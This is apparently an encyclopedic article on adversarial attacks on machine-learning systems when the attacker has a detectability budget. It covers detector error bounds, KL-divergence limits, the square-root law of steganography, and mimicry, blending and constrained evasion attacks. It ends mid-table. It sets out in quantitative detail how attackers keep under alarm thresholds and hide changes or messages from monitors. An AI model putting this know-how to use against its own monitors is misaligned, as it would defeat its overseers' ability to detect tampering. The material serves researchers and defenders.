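# Adversarial attacks under a detectability budget

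## Adversarial attacks, detectors and the idea of a detectability budget

An adversarial attack alters a machine-learning system's inputs, queries or training data to make the system fail. The usual target is a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to put each input into a category. A classifier might sort messages into "spam" or "wanted", or photographs of road signs into "stop" or "give way". The rule it learns normally has weak spots, where a slight and meaningless change to the input produces a different answer. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes deliberately to exploit such a weak spot.

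Most researchers who study these attacks ask how much harm a small change can do. Others ask the narrower question of how much harm an attacker can do while escaping notice over the whole attack. Such an attacker accepts some risk of an alarm, up to a limit called the detectability budget, written ε. The exposure of an attack, or of one step in it, is the amount of risk it incurs.

Attackers can intervene before or after training. In evasion, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, as when a spammer adds harmless words to a message until the filter lets it through. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the resulting model is flawed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, separates evasion from poisoning and subdivides evasion by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can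 calculate which change to an input raises the error fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, so they must find a weak spot by trial and error, and somebody may notice each attempt.

### Detectors and their errors

A detector is any rule, model or person that assigns a suspicion score to an input or a stretch of behaviour and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. Its false alarm rate α is the share of ordinary cases that set off an alarm, and its miss rate β is the share of attacks that do not. Lowering τ reduces misses but adds false alarms.

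Attackers have room to operate because operators must limit false alarms. A service that handles a million requests a day with a false-alarm rate α of 0.1% produces a thousand false alarms a day, which somebody has to review or ignore. The operator therefore keeps the threshold τ high enough to make the number of alarms manageable, and anything that scores below it passes.

Expected extra alarms are a convenient unit for a detectability budget. Suppose ordinary queries to a model trip the detector 0.1% of the time and an attacker's queries trip it 2.1% of the time. Each attacking query then adds 0.02 expected alarms, so a budget of ε = 0.2 allows ten such queries. Other authors measure detectability as a statistical distance between normal and attacked behaviour.

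### Limiting the size of a change, or limiting exposure

The standard formulation of an attack puts a cap r on how far the input may move. Write D for the damage and δ for the perturbation:

maximise D(δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size such as the largest change to any pixel. Under a detectability budget the attacker chooses a whole attack a, which may consist of many steps, and the constraint falls on its total exposure E:

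maximise D(a) subject to E(a) ≤ ε

The cap r often stands in for what a human would notice. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, object to evaluations that assume a fixed size beyond which detection is certain. They call this "a stark simplification" and report that in practice a suitable threshold is hard to find or may not exist. In their account, an attacker falls back on size when they lack access to the detector, and would otherwise optimise against it directly.

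A limit on the size of a change can allow very different attacks from a limit on its detectability. Suppose a learned controller cools a vaccine store whenever the thermometer reading reaches 8.0 °C, and the thermometer reports only in steps of half a degree. The store has warmed to 8.0 °C, and an attacker wants to keep the cooling off. Changing the reading to 7.9 would work, but the thermometer never produces that value, so a one-line check would catch the change every time and never raise a false alarm. Changing the reading to 5.0 would also work, and although this change is thirty times larger, 5.0 is an ordinary reading. A size limit of r = 0.5 would therefore allow the easily detected change to 7.9 but forbid the less conspicuous change to 5.0.

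A single false reading can look ordinary even when it is far from the true value, but repeating the change makes it easier to detect. If an attacker changes every 8.0 to 5.0 for a month, the high readings disappear from the log and 5.0 becomes suspiciously common. The detectability budget therefore covers the whole attack rather than each change separately.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, worked out how much damage an attacker gives up by keeping such frequencies intact. In their smallest example, an agent starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, observes which state it is in, and picks an action. Without an attack, its expected reward is 1. An attacker who always shows it the wrong state cuts the reward to 0, but the agent then observes the first state two thirds of the time instead of one third. A subtler attacker always shows the wrong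 state when the agent is in the first state, but only half the time when it is in the second. The agent then observes the first state with probability ½ × 2/3 = 1/3, as it would without an attack, so no test on the observations alone can reveal the attack. The agent's expected reward is now 1/6, so perfect concealment reduces the damage by only a sixth.

### What detection costs the attacker

An attacker who loses nothing when an alarm is raised has no reason to limit exposure, so a detectability budget assumes that detection carries a penalty. The penalty depends on the target. An operator who traces a series of flagged queries to one customer can block the account, forcing the attacker to start again under a new identity. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer who discovers poisoned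 data may throw away the training set, and then the attack achieves nothing. Machines that act in the world can switch to a fallback mode. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a defence of this type, in which an alarm triggers contingency measures that contain the damage.

Some attacks fall outside the subject because the attacker has little need to stay hidden. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues observe that aggressive attacks are common where the defender learns of them too late to intervene, as with denial of service, data theft and damage to physical equipment. A poisoning attack has to stay hidden until somebody trains a model on the data and uses it, because it does no harm before then.

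### Three ways to write the limit

**A hard constraint** is the form given above, in which exposure can never exceed ε. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' version, the attacker minimises the victim's reward while keeping the divergence between normal and attacked observations at or below ε. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026) applies the same kind of constraint to an insider who falsifies records within a team of robots run by language models. For each record, the insider chooses a probability distribution over possible lies. The budget a lie uses depends on its size and on q, the probability that somebody checks the record against an independent source. Expected damage and expected exposure are both linear in the probabilities that the insider chooses, so finding the worst attack is a linear program, a well-understood type of problem.

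The value of such a program is the worst-case undetected damage, the most harm that any attack can do within a given budget. This form is the most useful to defenders because it gives a ceiling on damage for each ε without assuming how cautious the attacker is. The ceiling can be above zero even at ε = 0. *When Stealth Requires Memory* (2026) considers an attacker who decides when to tamper with a transmitted signal while a monitor looks for correlations over time. Even with zero tolerance on every correlation, a tampering schedule that ignores the signal's content satisfies the constraint and still does damage.

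**A penalty.** Here the attacker subtracts exposure from damage, with a weight w between 0 and 1 that expresses an appetite for risk:

maximise w·D(a) − (1 − w)·E(a)

At w = 1 the attacker cares only about damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose this form because an attacker often does not know which defence is in place, and even when the defence is known, the region it rejects can be too complicated to optimise against. The weight is meaningful only once the two terms are on a common scale. In their unscaled trial, a poisoned data point jumped from far outside the clean data at w = 1 to well inside it at w = 0.6, with no intermediate positions. Dividing each term by a reference value made the transition gradual.

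Weights can also change during an attack. The attacker in *Learning to Attack* (2026) can tamper with only a limited number of rounds and scores each opportunity for its chance of success, its impact and its stealth. It gives more weight to impact while it has plenty of attacks left for the remaining rounds, and shifts weight to stealth as they run low. The budget in that work limits the number of attacks rather than exposure.

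An attack that maximises the penalised score (with w above zero) also solves the hard-constraint problem when ε equals the attack's own exposure, since any attack with more damage and no more exposure would have scored higher. The converse can fail because, for some budgets, the best attack doesn't maximise the penalised score at any weight. Franzmeyer and colleagues use this connection in their algorithm, which repeatedly raises the penalty on exposure when the attack's exposure is above ε and lowers it when the exposure is below ε.

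**A payoff that drops to zero on detection.** If p(a) is the probability that the defender detects the attack in time, the attacker's problem becomes:

maximise D(a)·(1 − p(a))

An attacker who maximises expected value has reason to be cautious even without a fixed limit ε. An attack worth 10 with a 90% chance of going undetected has an expected value of 9, while one worth 20 with a 40% chance has an expected value of 8, so the attacker prefers the milder attack. At a smooth optimum, a small relative increase in damage reduces the chance of going undetected by the same percentage. If detection also causes a loss C beyond the forfeited gain, such as the price of a new account, the attacker subtracts C·p(a), where p(a) is the probability that attack a is detected, and becomes more cautious.

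Klemenc and Trittenbach use the same product from the defender's side. They define the probability of damage as the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the chance that a successful attack goes undetected, and they propose that operators choose the model with the lowest probability of damage. The second factor is difficult to estimate. If the detector is a person, estimating it requires showing that person a great many altered inputs.

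### Origins in intrusion detection

The idea of a detectability budget comes from computer security. An intrusion detection system monitors a computer or network for signs of a break-in. Anomaly-based systems learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. One well-known design recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. During training it stored every run of six consecutive calls, and afterwards it counted the runs that were not in the store. Break-ins tended to produce many of these unfamiliar runs.

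Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, described how an intruder who knows how the detector works could evade it by imitating the program it monitors. Let A be the set of all system call sequences that the detector accepts and M the set of all sequences that achieve the intruder's aim. A mimicry attack exists exactly when A and M share a member. M is large because an intruder can pad a harmful sequence with calls that do nothing, and nearly every system call can serve as padding. Both sets are structured simply enough for a computer to search for a shared member, and the search took less than a second in Wagner and Soto's experiments.

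Wagner and Soto tried the method on pH, a detector of this design that also slowed a program down as mismatches accumulated. After two days of training on a file-transfer server, pH caught an undisguised published attack. The first search for a disguised version failed because three of the calls the attack needed could not be reached through normal operation. Wagner and Soto then substituted a sequence of eight calls with a similarly harmful effect, and the search found a version, padded to more than a hundred calls, that produced no mismatches when checked against the stored patterns. They never ran the disguised attack against a protected machine, and they tested only one attack on one application. By their own account, this shows that a risk exists but gives little indication of its size.

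An appendix to the paper contains something close to a detectability budget. Some versions of the detector tolerated occasional mismatches and raised an alarm only at, say, the seventh. Wagner and Soto modelled this by adding a counter to each state of the detector, so that the search could use up to six mismatches wherever they helped most. Another version counted only mismatches among the last twenty runs of calls. Under that rule old mismatches stop counting, so a patient intruder can wait and then cause more without raising an alarm.

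Four years later, *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, applied the idea to network traffic. The attacks targeted PAYL, a detector that learned how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length and scored new packets by their distance from that profile. Earlier attack tools made every copy of an attack look different, which defeats a search for known patterns but does not make the copies look normal. A blending attack re-encodes and pads its content so that its byte frequencies match those of ordinary traffic. The attacker needed only 8 to 40 normal packets to learn the profile, depending on packet length and the version of the detector.

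Fogla and colleagues also measured how a stricter threshold affects the attack. For 418-byte packets and the simpler version of PAYL, every disguised copy from the best earlier tool scored at least 872. The blended attack evaded detection at far lower thresholds if the attacker spread it over enough packets, because using more packets leaves more room for padding in each.

| False alarm rate α | Threshold τ | Packets needed to evade |
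|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 166.8 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 125.5 | 5 |
| 1% | 78.6 | 12 |
| 10% | 61.1 | 17 |

Even a detector that flagged one normal packet in ten, a rate few operators could tolerate, made the attack only about three times longer. This is partly because PAYL judged each packet alone, so seventeen packets just under the threshold raised no more alarms than one. A detector that kept a running total would have counted all seventeen.

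Fogla and Lee (2006) proved that finding the blend that best matches a normal profile is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. They also showed how to translate the problem into standard forms for which good solvers exist, and those solvers find blends that are close to the best. An attacker who only has to stay under a threshold does not need the best blend.

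## How exposure is measured and how it adds up

### Detection as a hypothesis test

A detector uses a hypothesis test to decide whether the observations follow their usual probability distribution, P₀, or the distribution they follow under attack, P₁. A detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random in a tenth of all cases has a false alarm rate α of 0.1 and a miss rate β of 0.9. Any such random rule gives α + β = 1, so a detector with that sum is useless, while a perfect detector has a sum of 0.

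The best detector computes the likelihood ratio P₁(x)/P₀(x), which is the probability of an observation x under attack divided by its probability without an attack, and raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other rule with the same false alarm rate misses fewer attacks. For a series of independent observations, the ratios multiply, so the detector can add their logarithms and compare the total with a threshold. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim of their attacks tests for tampering this way.

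Even this rule has a limit. Let A be the set of observations that set off the alarm. Then α = P₀(A) and β = 1 − P₁(A), so

α + β = 1 − [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

The bracket cannot exceed the total variation distance, TV(P₀, P₁), which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Therefore

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁)

and a likelihood-ratio rule with a threshold of 1 reaches equality.

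In the earlier example with two starting states, the crude attack makes the agent observe the first state in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, so the total variation distance is 1/3. The best detector for a single episode raises an alarm whenever the agent observes the first state. Its false alarm and miss rates are both 1/3, so α + β = 2/3. Over ten independent episodes, a detector that counts first-state observations lowers α + β to about 0.29.

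### Why budgets use KL divergence

Total variation distance gives the exact limit but is awkward for long attacks, because the distance for ten episodes does not follow simply from the distance for one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is easier to handle. It is an average log-likelihood ratio, taken over data in which nothing is wrong:

D(P₀‖P₁) = average of ln(P₀(x)/P₁(x)) for x drawn from P₀

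For n independent observations, the total divergence is n times the divergence of one. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(D/2), then turns divergence back into a limit on errors. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, combine these steps in their analysis of hidden radio signals. With D as the divergence of a single observation, the result is

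α + β ≥ 1 − √(nD/2)

For the two-state agent, D is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.231 per episode. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance for one episode at 0.340, close to the true 0.333. For ten episodes the bound is above 1, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1, while the true distance is 0.71. The inequality is informative only when the total divergence is small, but a cautious attacker keeps it small anyway.

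Take a budget of ε = 0.02, measured in KL divergence over the whole attack. The total variation distance is then at most 0.1, so α + β is at least 0.9, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate catches at most 11% of attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a sharper inequality that connects the error rates to the total divergence directly:

α ln(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) ≤ D(P₀‖P₁)

With α = 1% and a total divergence of 0.02, this lowers the ceiling from 11% to about 4.4%.

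KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose an attacker picks one thermometer reading in a hundred at random and replaces it with 7.9 °C, a value the instrument never produces. D(P₀‖P₁) is only about 0.01 per reading, but D(P₁‖P₀) is infinite because 7.9 °C has zero probability under P₀. Pinsker's inequality holds for either order, so a small divergence in one direction limits how well any detector can perform. Franzmeyer et al. and Bash et al. both use D(P₀‖P₁).

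### One known detector or every possible one

A budget in KL divergence or total variation distance holds against every possible detector. A detector raises an alarm with probability 1 − β during an attack and α otherwise. The attack therefore raises the alarm probability by 1 − β − α, an increase that can't exceed the total variation distance. An attack with a KL budget of 0.02 raises any detector's alarm probability by at most 0.1.

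An attacker who knows which detector is in use can instead set the budget in terms of that detector's score, or the number of extra alarms the attack is likely to trigger. An attack that uses none of this budget may still be obvious to a different detector. For example, a detector that counts values would easily catch the month of false 5.0 °C readings.

An attacker needs to know much less about normal data to evade one detector than to evade every possible test. Fogla and colleagues evaded the network monitor PAYL using no more than 40 normal packets. Now suppose an attacker replaces n sensor readings with invented ones that should pass any test. The genuine readings are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker estimates their mean from m genuine readings. The squared error of that estimate averages 1/m, so each invented reading adds an average divergence of 1/(2m), for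 a total of n/(2m). To invent 10,000 readings with a total divergence of 0.02, the attacker needs 250,000 genuine ones.

Defenders have a similar difficulty, because the likelihood ratio requires both P₀ and P₁, and the attacker does not reveal P₁. A working detector therefore usually misses more attacks than the theoretical best. Defenders should treat the damage possible within a KL budget as the minimum to expect from a skilled attacker, since one who only has to evade the installed detector may do considerably more.

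### Alarms over many attempts

Suppose each attempt sets off an alarm with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of being detected, the total probability of detection reaches 63% after 100 attempts. To keep the total at 5%, an attacker needs a p of about 0.0005 for 100 attempts and about 0.00005 for 1,000. When the total is small, it is close to np, where n is the number of attempts, so the risk the attacker can take on each attempt is roughly inversely proportional to n.

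The probability of an alarm and the expected number of alarms are different budgets. Over 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of raising an alarm, the expected number is 1, but there is a 37% chance of no alarms at all. The attacker should budget the probability if a single alarm would end the attack. The expected number is more useful when the operator tolerates a few alarms.

Operators often have to tolerate a few alarms before blocking an account. At the earlier alarm rates of 0.1% for ordinary queries and 2.1% for an attacker's, about 9.5% of honest customers cause at least one alarm in 100 queries and would lose their accounts if the operator blocked at the first alarm. Waiting for a second alarm reduces that to about 0.5% and still stops 62% of attackers.

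The formula also depends on the attempts being independent. A detector that always gives the same score to the same input will pass the hundredth copy if it passed the first, so repeating an input leaves the total risk at p. Depending on how the alarms are related, the total risk can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 1.

Evidence can accumulate even if no alarm sounds, because a defender who stored the scores can pool them later. KL divergence measures this pooled evidence, and it grows in a way that favours small changes.

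### The square-root law

Let each of n observations be a number with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 around a known mean of zero, and let the attacker shift every one by μ. For a single observation x,

ln(P₀(x)/P₁(x)) = μ²/2 − μx

Since x averages zero when nothing is wrong, the divergence is μ²/2 for one observation and nμ²/2 for all of them. Keeping the total at or below ε requires

μ ≤ √(2ε/n), and therefore nμ ≤ √(2εn)

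The summed shift can grow with the square root of the number of observations, but no faster. For ε = 0.02, which keeps α + β at 0.9 or more, the limits are:

| Observations n | Largest shift μ for each | Summed shift nμ | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 20 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 200 | 1,000 |

In every row the summed shift is a fifth of the sum's standard deviation, so it is equally hard to distinguish from chance. The divergence the attacker is allowed per observation shrinks as 1/n, just as the permitted alarm probability did. But divergence grows with the square of the shift, so the shift has to shrink only as 1/√n.

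Bash and colleagues note that in any smooth family of distributions, not just Gaussian noise, a small change δ in a parameter produces a divergence of about Jδ²/2. Here J is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. If an attacker ignores the law and keeps the shift fixed as the number of observations n grows, the best detector's miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate falls roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the divergence for one observation.

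The total damage the law permits depends on how damage relates to the shift. If a tampered meter under-reports slightly each day, the damage is proportional to the summed shift and keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If the damage from each observation is proportional to the square of its shift, the total is proportional to nμ², which cannot exceed 2ε however long the attack lasts.

The attacker can make larger shifts if the defender can't predict the direction of each one. Bash and colleagues analyze the case where every observation moves up or down at random by a fixed amount a. Each observation then adds a divergence of only about a⁴/4 when a is small. With ε = 0.02 and n = 10,000, a can be 0.053, compared with 0.002 when all shifts point the same way. But random shifts largely cancel in the sum, so they help only an attacker whose damage does not depend on the sum.

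### Shifting only some of the inputs

An attacker may prefer to leave most inputs alone and shift a few by a noticeable amount. Suppose they select each input at random with probability π and shift the selected ones by μ. Each input then follows a mixture of the two distributions:

P₁ = (1 − π)·N(0, 1) + π·N(μ, 1)

where N(μ, 1) is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Let L(x) = e^(μx − μ²/2) be the likelihood ratio between a shifted and an unshifted input, so that P₁/P₀ = 1 + π(L − 1). A standard inequality limits the divergence D(P₁‖P₀) to the average squared distance of this ratio from 1, taken under P₀. L averages 1 and L² averages e^(μ²), which gives

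total divergence ≤ nπ²(e^(μ²) − 1)

For n = 10,000, μ = 1 and ε = 0.02, π can be about 0.0011, so the attacker can shift about 11 of the 10,000 inputs. This bound is cautious because the true divergence is only about half the bound when π is small, and an exact calculation allows roughly 15. The number of shifted inputs again grows with √n, so the attacker can shift about 108 of a million inputs under the same bound. The term e^(μ²) rises steeply with μ, which matters when an attacker chooses between a few large changes and many small ones.

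The calculation works only if the defender has no information about which inputs the attacker selected. A defender who knew the 11 positions could ignore the other inputs. Each shifted input would then contribute 1/2 to the divergence, for a total of 5.5, which is 275 times the budget.

### Origins in hidden messages

The square-root law comes from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking object such as a photograph. In the usual set-up, Alice alters a cover object to send Bob a message, and a warden inspects everything that passes between them. In 1998, Cachin proposed measuring Alice's security by the KL divergence between the distributions of untouched and altered covers. Under his definition, which *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) also adopts, a system is perfectly secure when the two distributions are identical. Franzmeyer and colleagues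 used this model as the basis for their limit on attacks against agents.

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) traces the square-root law back to a 2004 empirical study, which suggested that the safe size of a message grows more slowly than the cover. The conjecture followed in 2005 and a first proof in 2006. In the simplest version, the cover is a string of n independent random bits. Hiding a message affects about m of them, and an affected bit is 1 with a different probability from an untouched one. The warden counts the ones. The count varies by chance on the order of √n, while the message shifts it by an amount proportional to m. If m grows faster than √n, the warden's error rate goes to zero. If m grows more slowly, the total divergence, which is of order m²/n, goes to zero and every detector fails. A photograph with four times as many pixels can therefore safely carry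 only about twice as many changes.

The result also has some experimental support. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) adapted the theory to a single cover and tested it on three real hiding methods. Ker reports that the performance of detectors at the time followed the law.

Independent bits model photographs poorly because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before it. Ker conjectured that the law also holds for more general images if the dependence between pixels fades exponentially with distance.

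Ker also proved that Alice and Bob must share a secret key that tells them where the message is, and that the key's length must be at least proportional to the message's. With a shorter key, there are so few possible sets of positions that a warden who checks them all can detect the message more reliably than the square-root law suggests. This generalizes the point about the 11 shifted inputs. An attacker who picks inputs by a predictable rule loses much of the calculated protection.

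Bash and colleagues extended the law to radio. Alice sends Bob a weak signal, and the warden has to decide whether his receiver is picking up that signal or only background noise. If Alice and Bob share a long enough secret and Alice knows a lower limit on the warden's noise, she can send on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel while keeping α + β as close to 1 as she likes. If she doesn't know such a limit, the number of bits she can send grows more slowly than √n.

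Bash and colleagues also showed that the limit holds even against a crude detector. Their warden knows nothing about Alice's code and averages the squares of his n readings. Chance moves this average by an amount of order 1/√n, so if Alice's average power shrinks more slowly than that, the warden's errors go to zero as n grows. If she keeps her power low enough to hide, Bob can't reliably decode a message longer than order √n. In this problem, the limit grows with n at about the same rate whether Alice has to evade one simple, known detector or all possible detectors.

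### Attackers who see the data before changing it

So far, the attacker has chosen shifts blind, without seeing the noise they would be added to. But many attackers on machine-learning systems, such as those who intercept sensor readings or edit a data set, know each original value and can choose the change to suit it.

Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, calculated how much this helps. The data are *n* independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After seeing them all, the attacker may raise each value by *a*, lower it by *a* or leave it unchanged. The defender knows *a* but sees only the resulting values.

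To detect such changes, the defender can divide the number line into bins of width a centred on 0, ±a, ±2a and so on, labelled alternately even and odd. Normal data fall into even bins more often because the central bin is even. Let G(a) be this surplus, the probability of an even bin minus the probability of an odd one. A change of exactly a, up or down, always moves a value from an even bin to an odd one or back. If the share of values the attacker leaves unchanged is less than G(a), the surplus falls measurably below G(a), and with enough data the defender can detect the attack reliably.

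If the attacker can leave slightly more than that share unchanged, no test works. Smirnov constructs a random rule that sends each value up, down or nowhere, with probabilities that depend on the value. The rule is balanced so that as much probability flows into every part of the distribution as flows out. The altered values are then independent Gaussian draws just like the originals. From Smirnov's formula, the share that must stay unchanged is:

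| Size of each change a | Share left unchanged, G(a) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 73% |

At a = 1, Smirnov's attacker, who has seen the data, can therefore alter about 9,900 of 10,000 values in a way that no test can detect. The blind attacker above could shift only about 11 by the same amount, but those shifts all push the average in one direction. Smirnov's attacker leaves the distribution of the average unchanged, and so does damage only where individual values matter, for instance if each one decides how a single patient or transaction is treated.

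Smirnov also treats an attacker who has to change every value. The critical size is then c/√(ln n). For large n, the defender can detect changes with c above 3.14 and has no reliable test when c is below 2.22. A blind attacker, who changes values in random directions, faces a far stricter limit, because those changes become detectable once they shrink more slowly than n^(−1/4). For n = 10,000 and changes of 0.6, Smirnov's construction keeps α + β at 0.98 or more. A blind attacker who moved every value by 0.6 would raise the average of the squares by about 25 times its normal standard deviation.

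Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin (2024), in *Can we spot a fake?*, ask the same question about an attacker who may add any vector of at least a given length r to the data. Here length means the square root of the summed squares. The threshold for detection turns out to be about 2√n. Gaussian data are symmetric, so reversing the sign of every value leaves the distribution unchanged, and that reversal is a move of length about 2√n. A length well beyond this makes the values abnormally large on the whole, which the defender notices. For n = 10,000 and α + β of at least 0.9, the possible lengths compare as follows:

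| Attack on 10,000 values | Length of the total change |
|---|---|
| Same shift for every value | 0.2 |
| Equal shifts with random signs, chosen blind | 5.3 |
| Sign reversal after seeing the data | about 200 |

A size limit of r = 0.2 would thus forbid changes a thousand times as long that no detector could notice.

Mendelson and colleagues also cover an attacker who can alter at most s values. The attacker reverses the signs of the s values largest in magnitude, and the defender's best check is whether the sum of their squares is abnormally large. The threshold is of order √(s·ln(en/s)), where e is 2.718. The reversals stay invisible because the attacker chooses values by magnitude alone and each value is equally likely to be positive or negative. Real data often lack this symmetry. The detection guarantee extends to any distribution, but for non-Gaussian data the proof that hiding is possible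 needs independent, symmetric and bounded values.

They also conjectured that a geometric quantity, the focused width, determines the threshold for every symmetric set of permitted changes. The focused width roughly measures how rich a family of directions the defender has to monitor. Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, disproved the conjecture for sets in which every value must move by an odd multiple of a step r. Huang's test applies a cosine of period 2r to each value and sums the results. Every permitted change flips the sign of every term, so a sum that is normally positive turns negative whichever change the attacker chose. For n = 10,000 and r = 1.2, Huang's bound puts both error rates below 1%. As n grows, the true threshold falls towards zero while the focused width stays near 0.8. A defender who monitors only averages along fixed directions will miss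 the regular trace that fixed-step changes leave.

In other cases the attacker wants to spoil a test of the whole data set. In *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021) consider a tester who has n records, each in one of k categories, and wants to know whether they come from a given reference distribution. The attacker sees every record and rewrites some of them. Once the rewritten share is well above the smaller of 1/√n and 1/√k, the tester can reliably detect only significantly larger departures from the reference. With 10,000 records and 100 categories, that benchmark is 1%, or 100 records, which is again the square root of n.

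### Where the law fails

The square-root law assumes that the defender knows the normal distribution exactly, but a defender usually estimates it from past data. Suppose the defender estimates the normal mean from m clean records and compares it with the average of n new ones. Chance alone moves the difference by about √(1/n + 1/m), and an attacker who stays within a fifth of that can shift every input by 0.2·√(1/n + 1/m). This limit stays above 0.2/√m however large n gets. With 10,000 clean records and a million new ones, the summed shift can reach about 2,000, ten times the 200 possible under the square-root law. Beyond that point, the summed shift grows in proportion to n.

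The attacker may also create the uncertainty. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) analyses a sender who is helped by a jammer and relies on the warden being unsure what distribution his readings should follow.

Normal data can also vary from one object to the next. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) uses the law to calculate how much hidden data would keep images of different sizes equally secure, but warns that the formula does not work in practice as it stands. A uniform image can hide far less data than a heavily textured one of the same size. For an attacker, n alone is therefore a poor guide to the budget, and noisy inputs hide changes better than less noisy ones.

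Dependence between observations can help either the attacker or the detector. Suppose readings arrive in groups of ten that share exactly the same noise. If the attacker shifts whole groups, the detector has only n/10 independent observations, and for n = 10,000 the summed shift can be 63 instead of 20. If the attacker shifts only one reading in a group, the mismatch reveals the attack immediately. The extension to Markov covers shows that the law still holds when dependence fades quickly. If all the readings share one unknown offset, their average does not converge to a known value, so the attacker can hide a constant shift in the offset, and the total shift grows in proportion to n.

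Finally, the law does not limit an attack that leaves the distribution unchanged, since the divergence is then zero however many observations the attacker alters. The sign reversals above and the subtler attack on the two-state agent are both of this type. In steganography, the amount that Alice can hide without changing the distribution grows in proportion to the size of the cover. Ker describes two methods. If Alice knows the exact distribution of covers, she can construct altered ones that match it. If she can draw as many genuine covers as she likes, she can keep drawing until one happens to encode her message, although this takes a lot of work and suits only very short messages. Wang and Moulin (2008), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, found that in one model with binary covers, requiring a perfect match does not reduce capacity.

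These exceptions have led to disagreement about how far the law reaches. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking it "with a pinch of salt", because some models of hidden communication allow message length to grow in direct proportion to n. It attributes the difference mainly to what each side regards as a realistic method. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* explains that steganography is an exception because Alice can rewrite the cover itself, whereas a radio sender can only add a signal to noise she can't control. Filler, Ker and Fridrich doubt that anyone will ever build a perfectly secure system for complex covers such as digital media, because neither Alice nor the warden knows their distribution exactly.

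## Altering a single input while a detector watches

An attacker who alters one input to a guarded classifier has to meet three conditions. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered one, f the classifier, t the wrong answer that the attacker wants and s the detector's suspicion score. The attacker needs

f(x′) = t, s(x′) ≤ τ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The second condition imposes the detectability budget as a hard constraint on a single input. If the detector's score exceeds τ, the system discards the classifier's answer and the attack fails.

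Most work on this problem assumes a white-box attacker with copies of both the classifier and the detector. Such an attacker can test inputs privately and risks detection only when submitting the finished one.

### Why two nonlinear conditions are harder than one

Without a detector, the attacker defines a loss L(x′) that falls as the classifier comes to favour t, and lowers it by projected gradient descent. At each round the attacker computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest, takes a small step of size η, and moves the result back to the nearest permitted input if it has strayed too far from x:

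x_{i+1} = Π_r(x_i − η∇L(x_i))

The correction Π_r is simple. If r caps the change to any one pixel, Π_r reduces any larger change to r. The classifier is complicated, but it appears only in the objective, where the attacker just needs its gradient.

As Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain, a detector spoils this arrangement. The classifier and the detector are both nonlinear, and only one of them can be the objective. The other becomes a constraint, and the inputs that satisfy it form an irregular region with no simple way back in. Attackers have usually responded by adding the two together and minimising

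L(x′) + λ·s(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

where the weight λ sets the importance of evading the detector.

This can fail even when a single number u between 0 and 1 describes the change. Suppose the classifier errs when u is above 0.4 and the detector raises an alarm when u is above 0.6, so any value in between is a successful attack. Let L = 0.4 − u and s − τ = u − 0.6. The weighted sum L + λ(s − τ) is then (λ − 1)u plus a constant. Descent drives u to 1 if λ is below 1, which sets off the alarm, and to 0 if λ is above 1, where the classifier makes no error. No weight makes the search settle between 0.4 and 0.6.

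Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, meaning that the attack keeps improving a condition it has already met while the other remains unmet. Real losses are curved, so a suitable weight may exist, but the attacker does not know it in advance. In the worst case, the suitable weight changes during the search.

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, measured a similar failure on tabular records, where the second condition is a set of exact rules. In a loan application, for example, the monthly instalment is calculated from the amount, interest rate and term. Every genuine record obeys that formula, so any violation reveals the attack. The other data set below describes network traffic, some of it from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). Each figure is a percentage of the original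 records.

| Data | Attack | Meets the rules | Fools the classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
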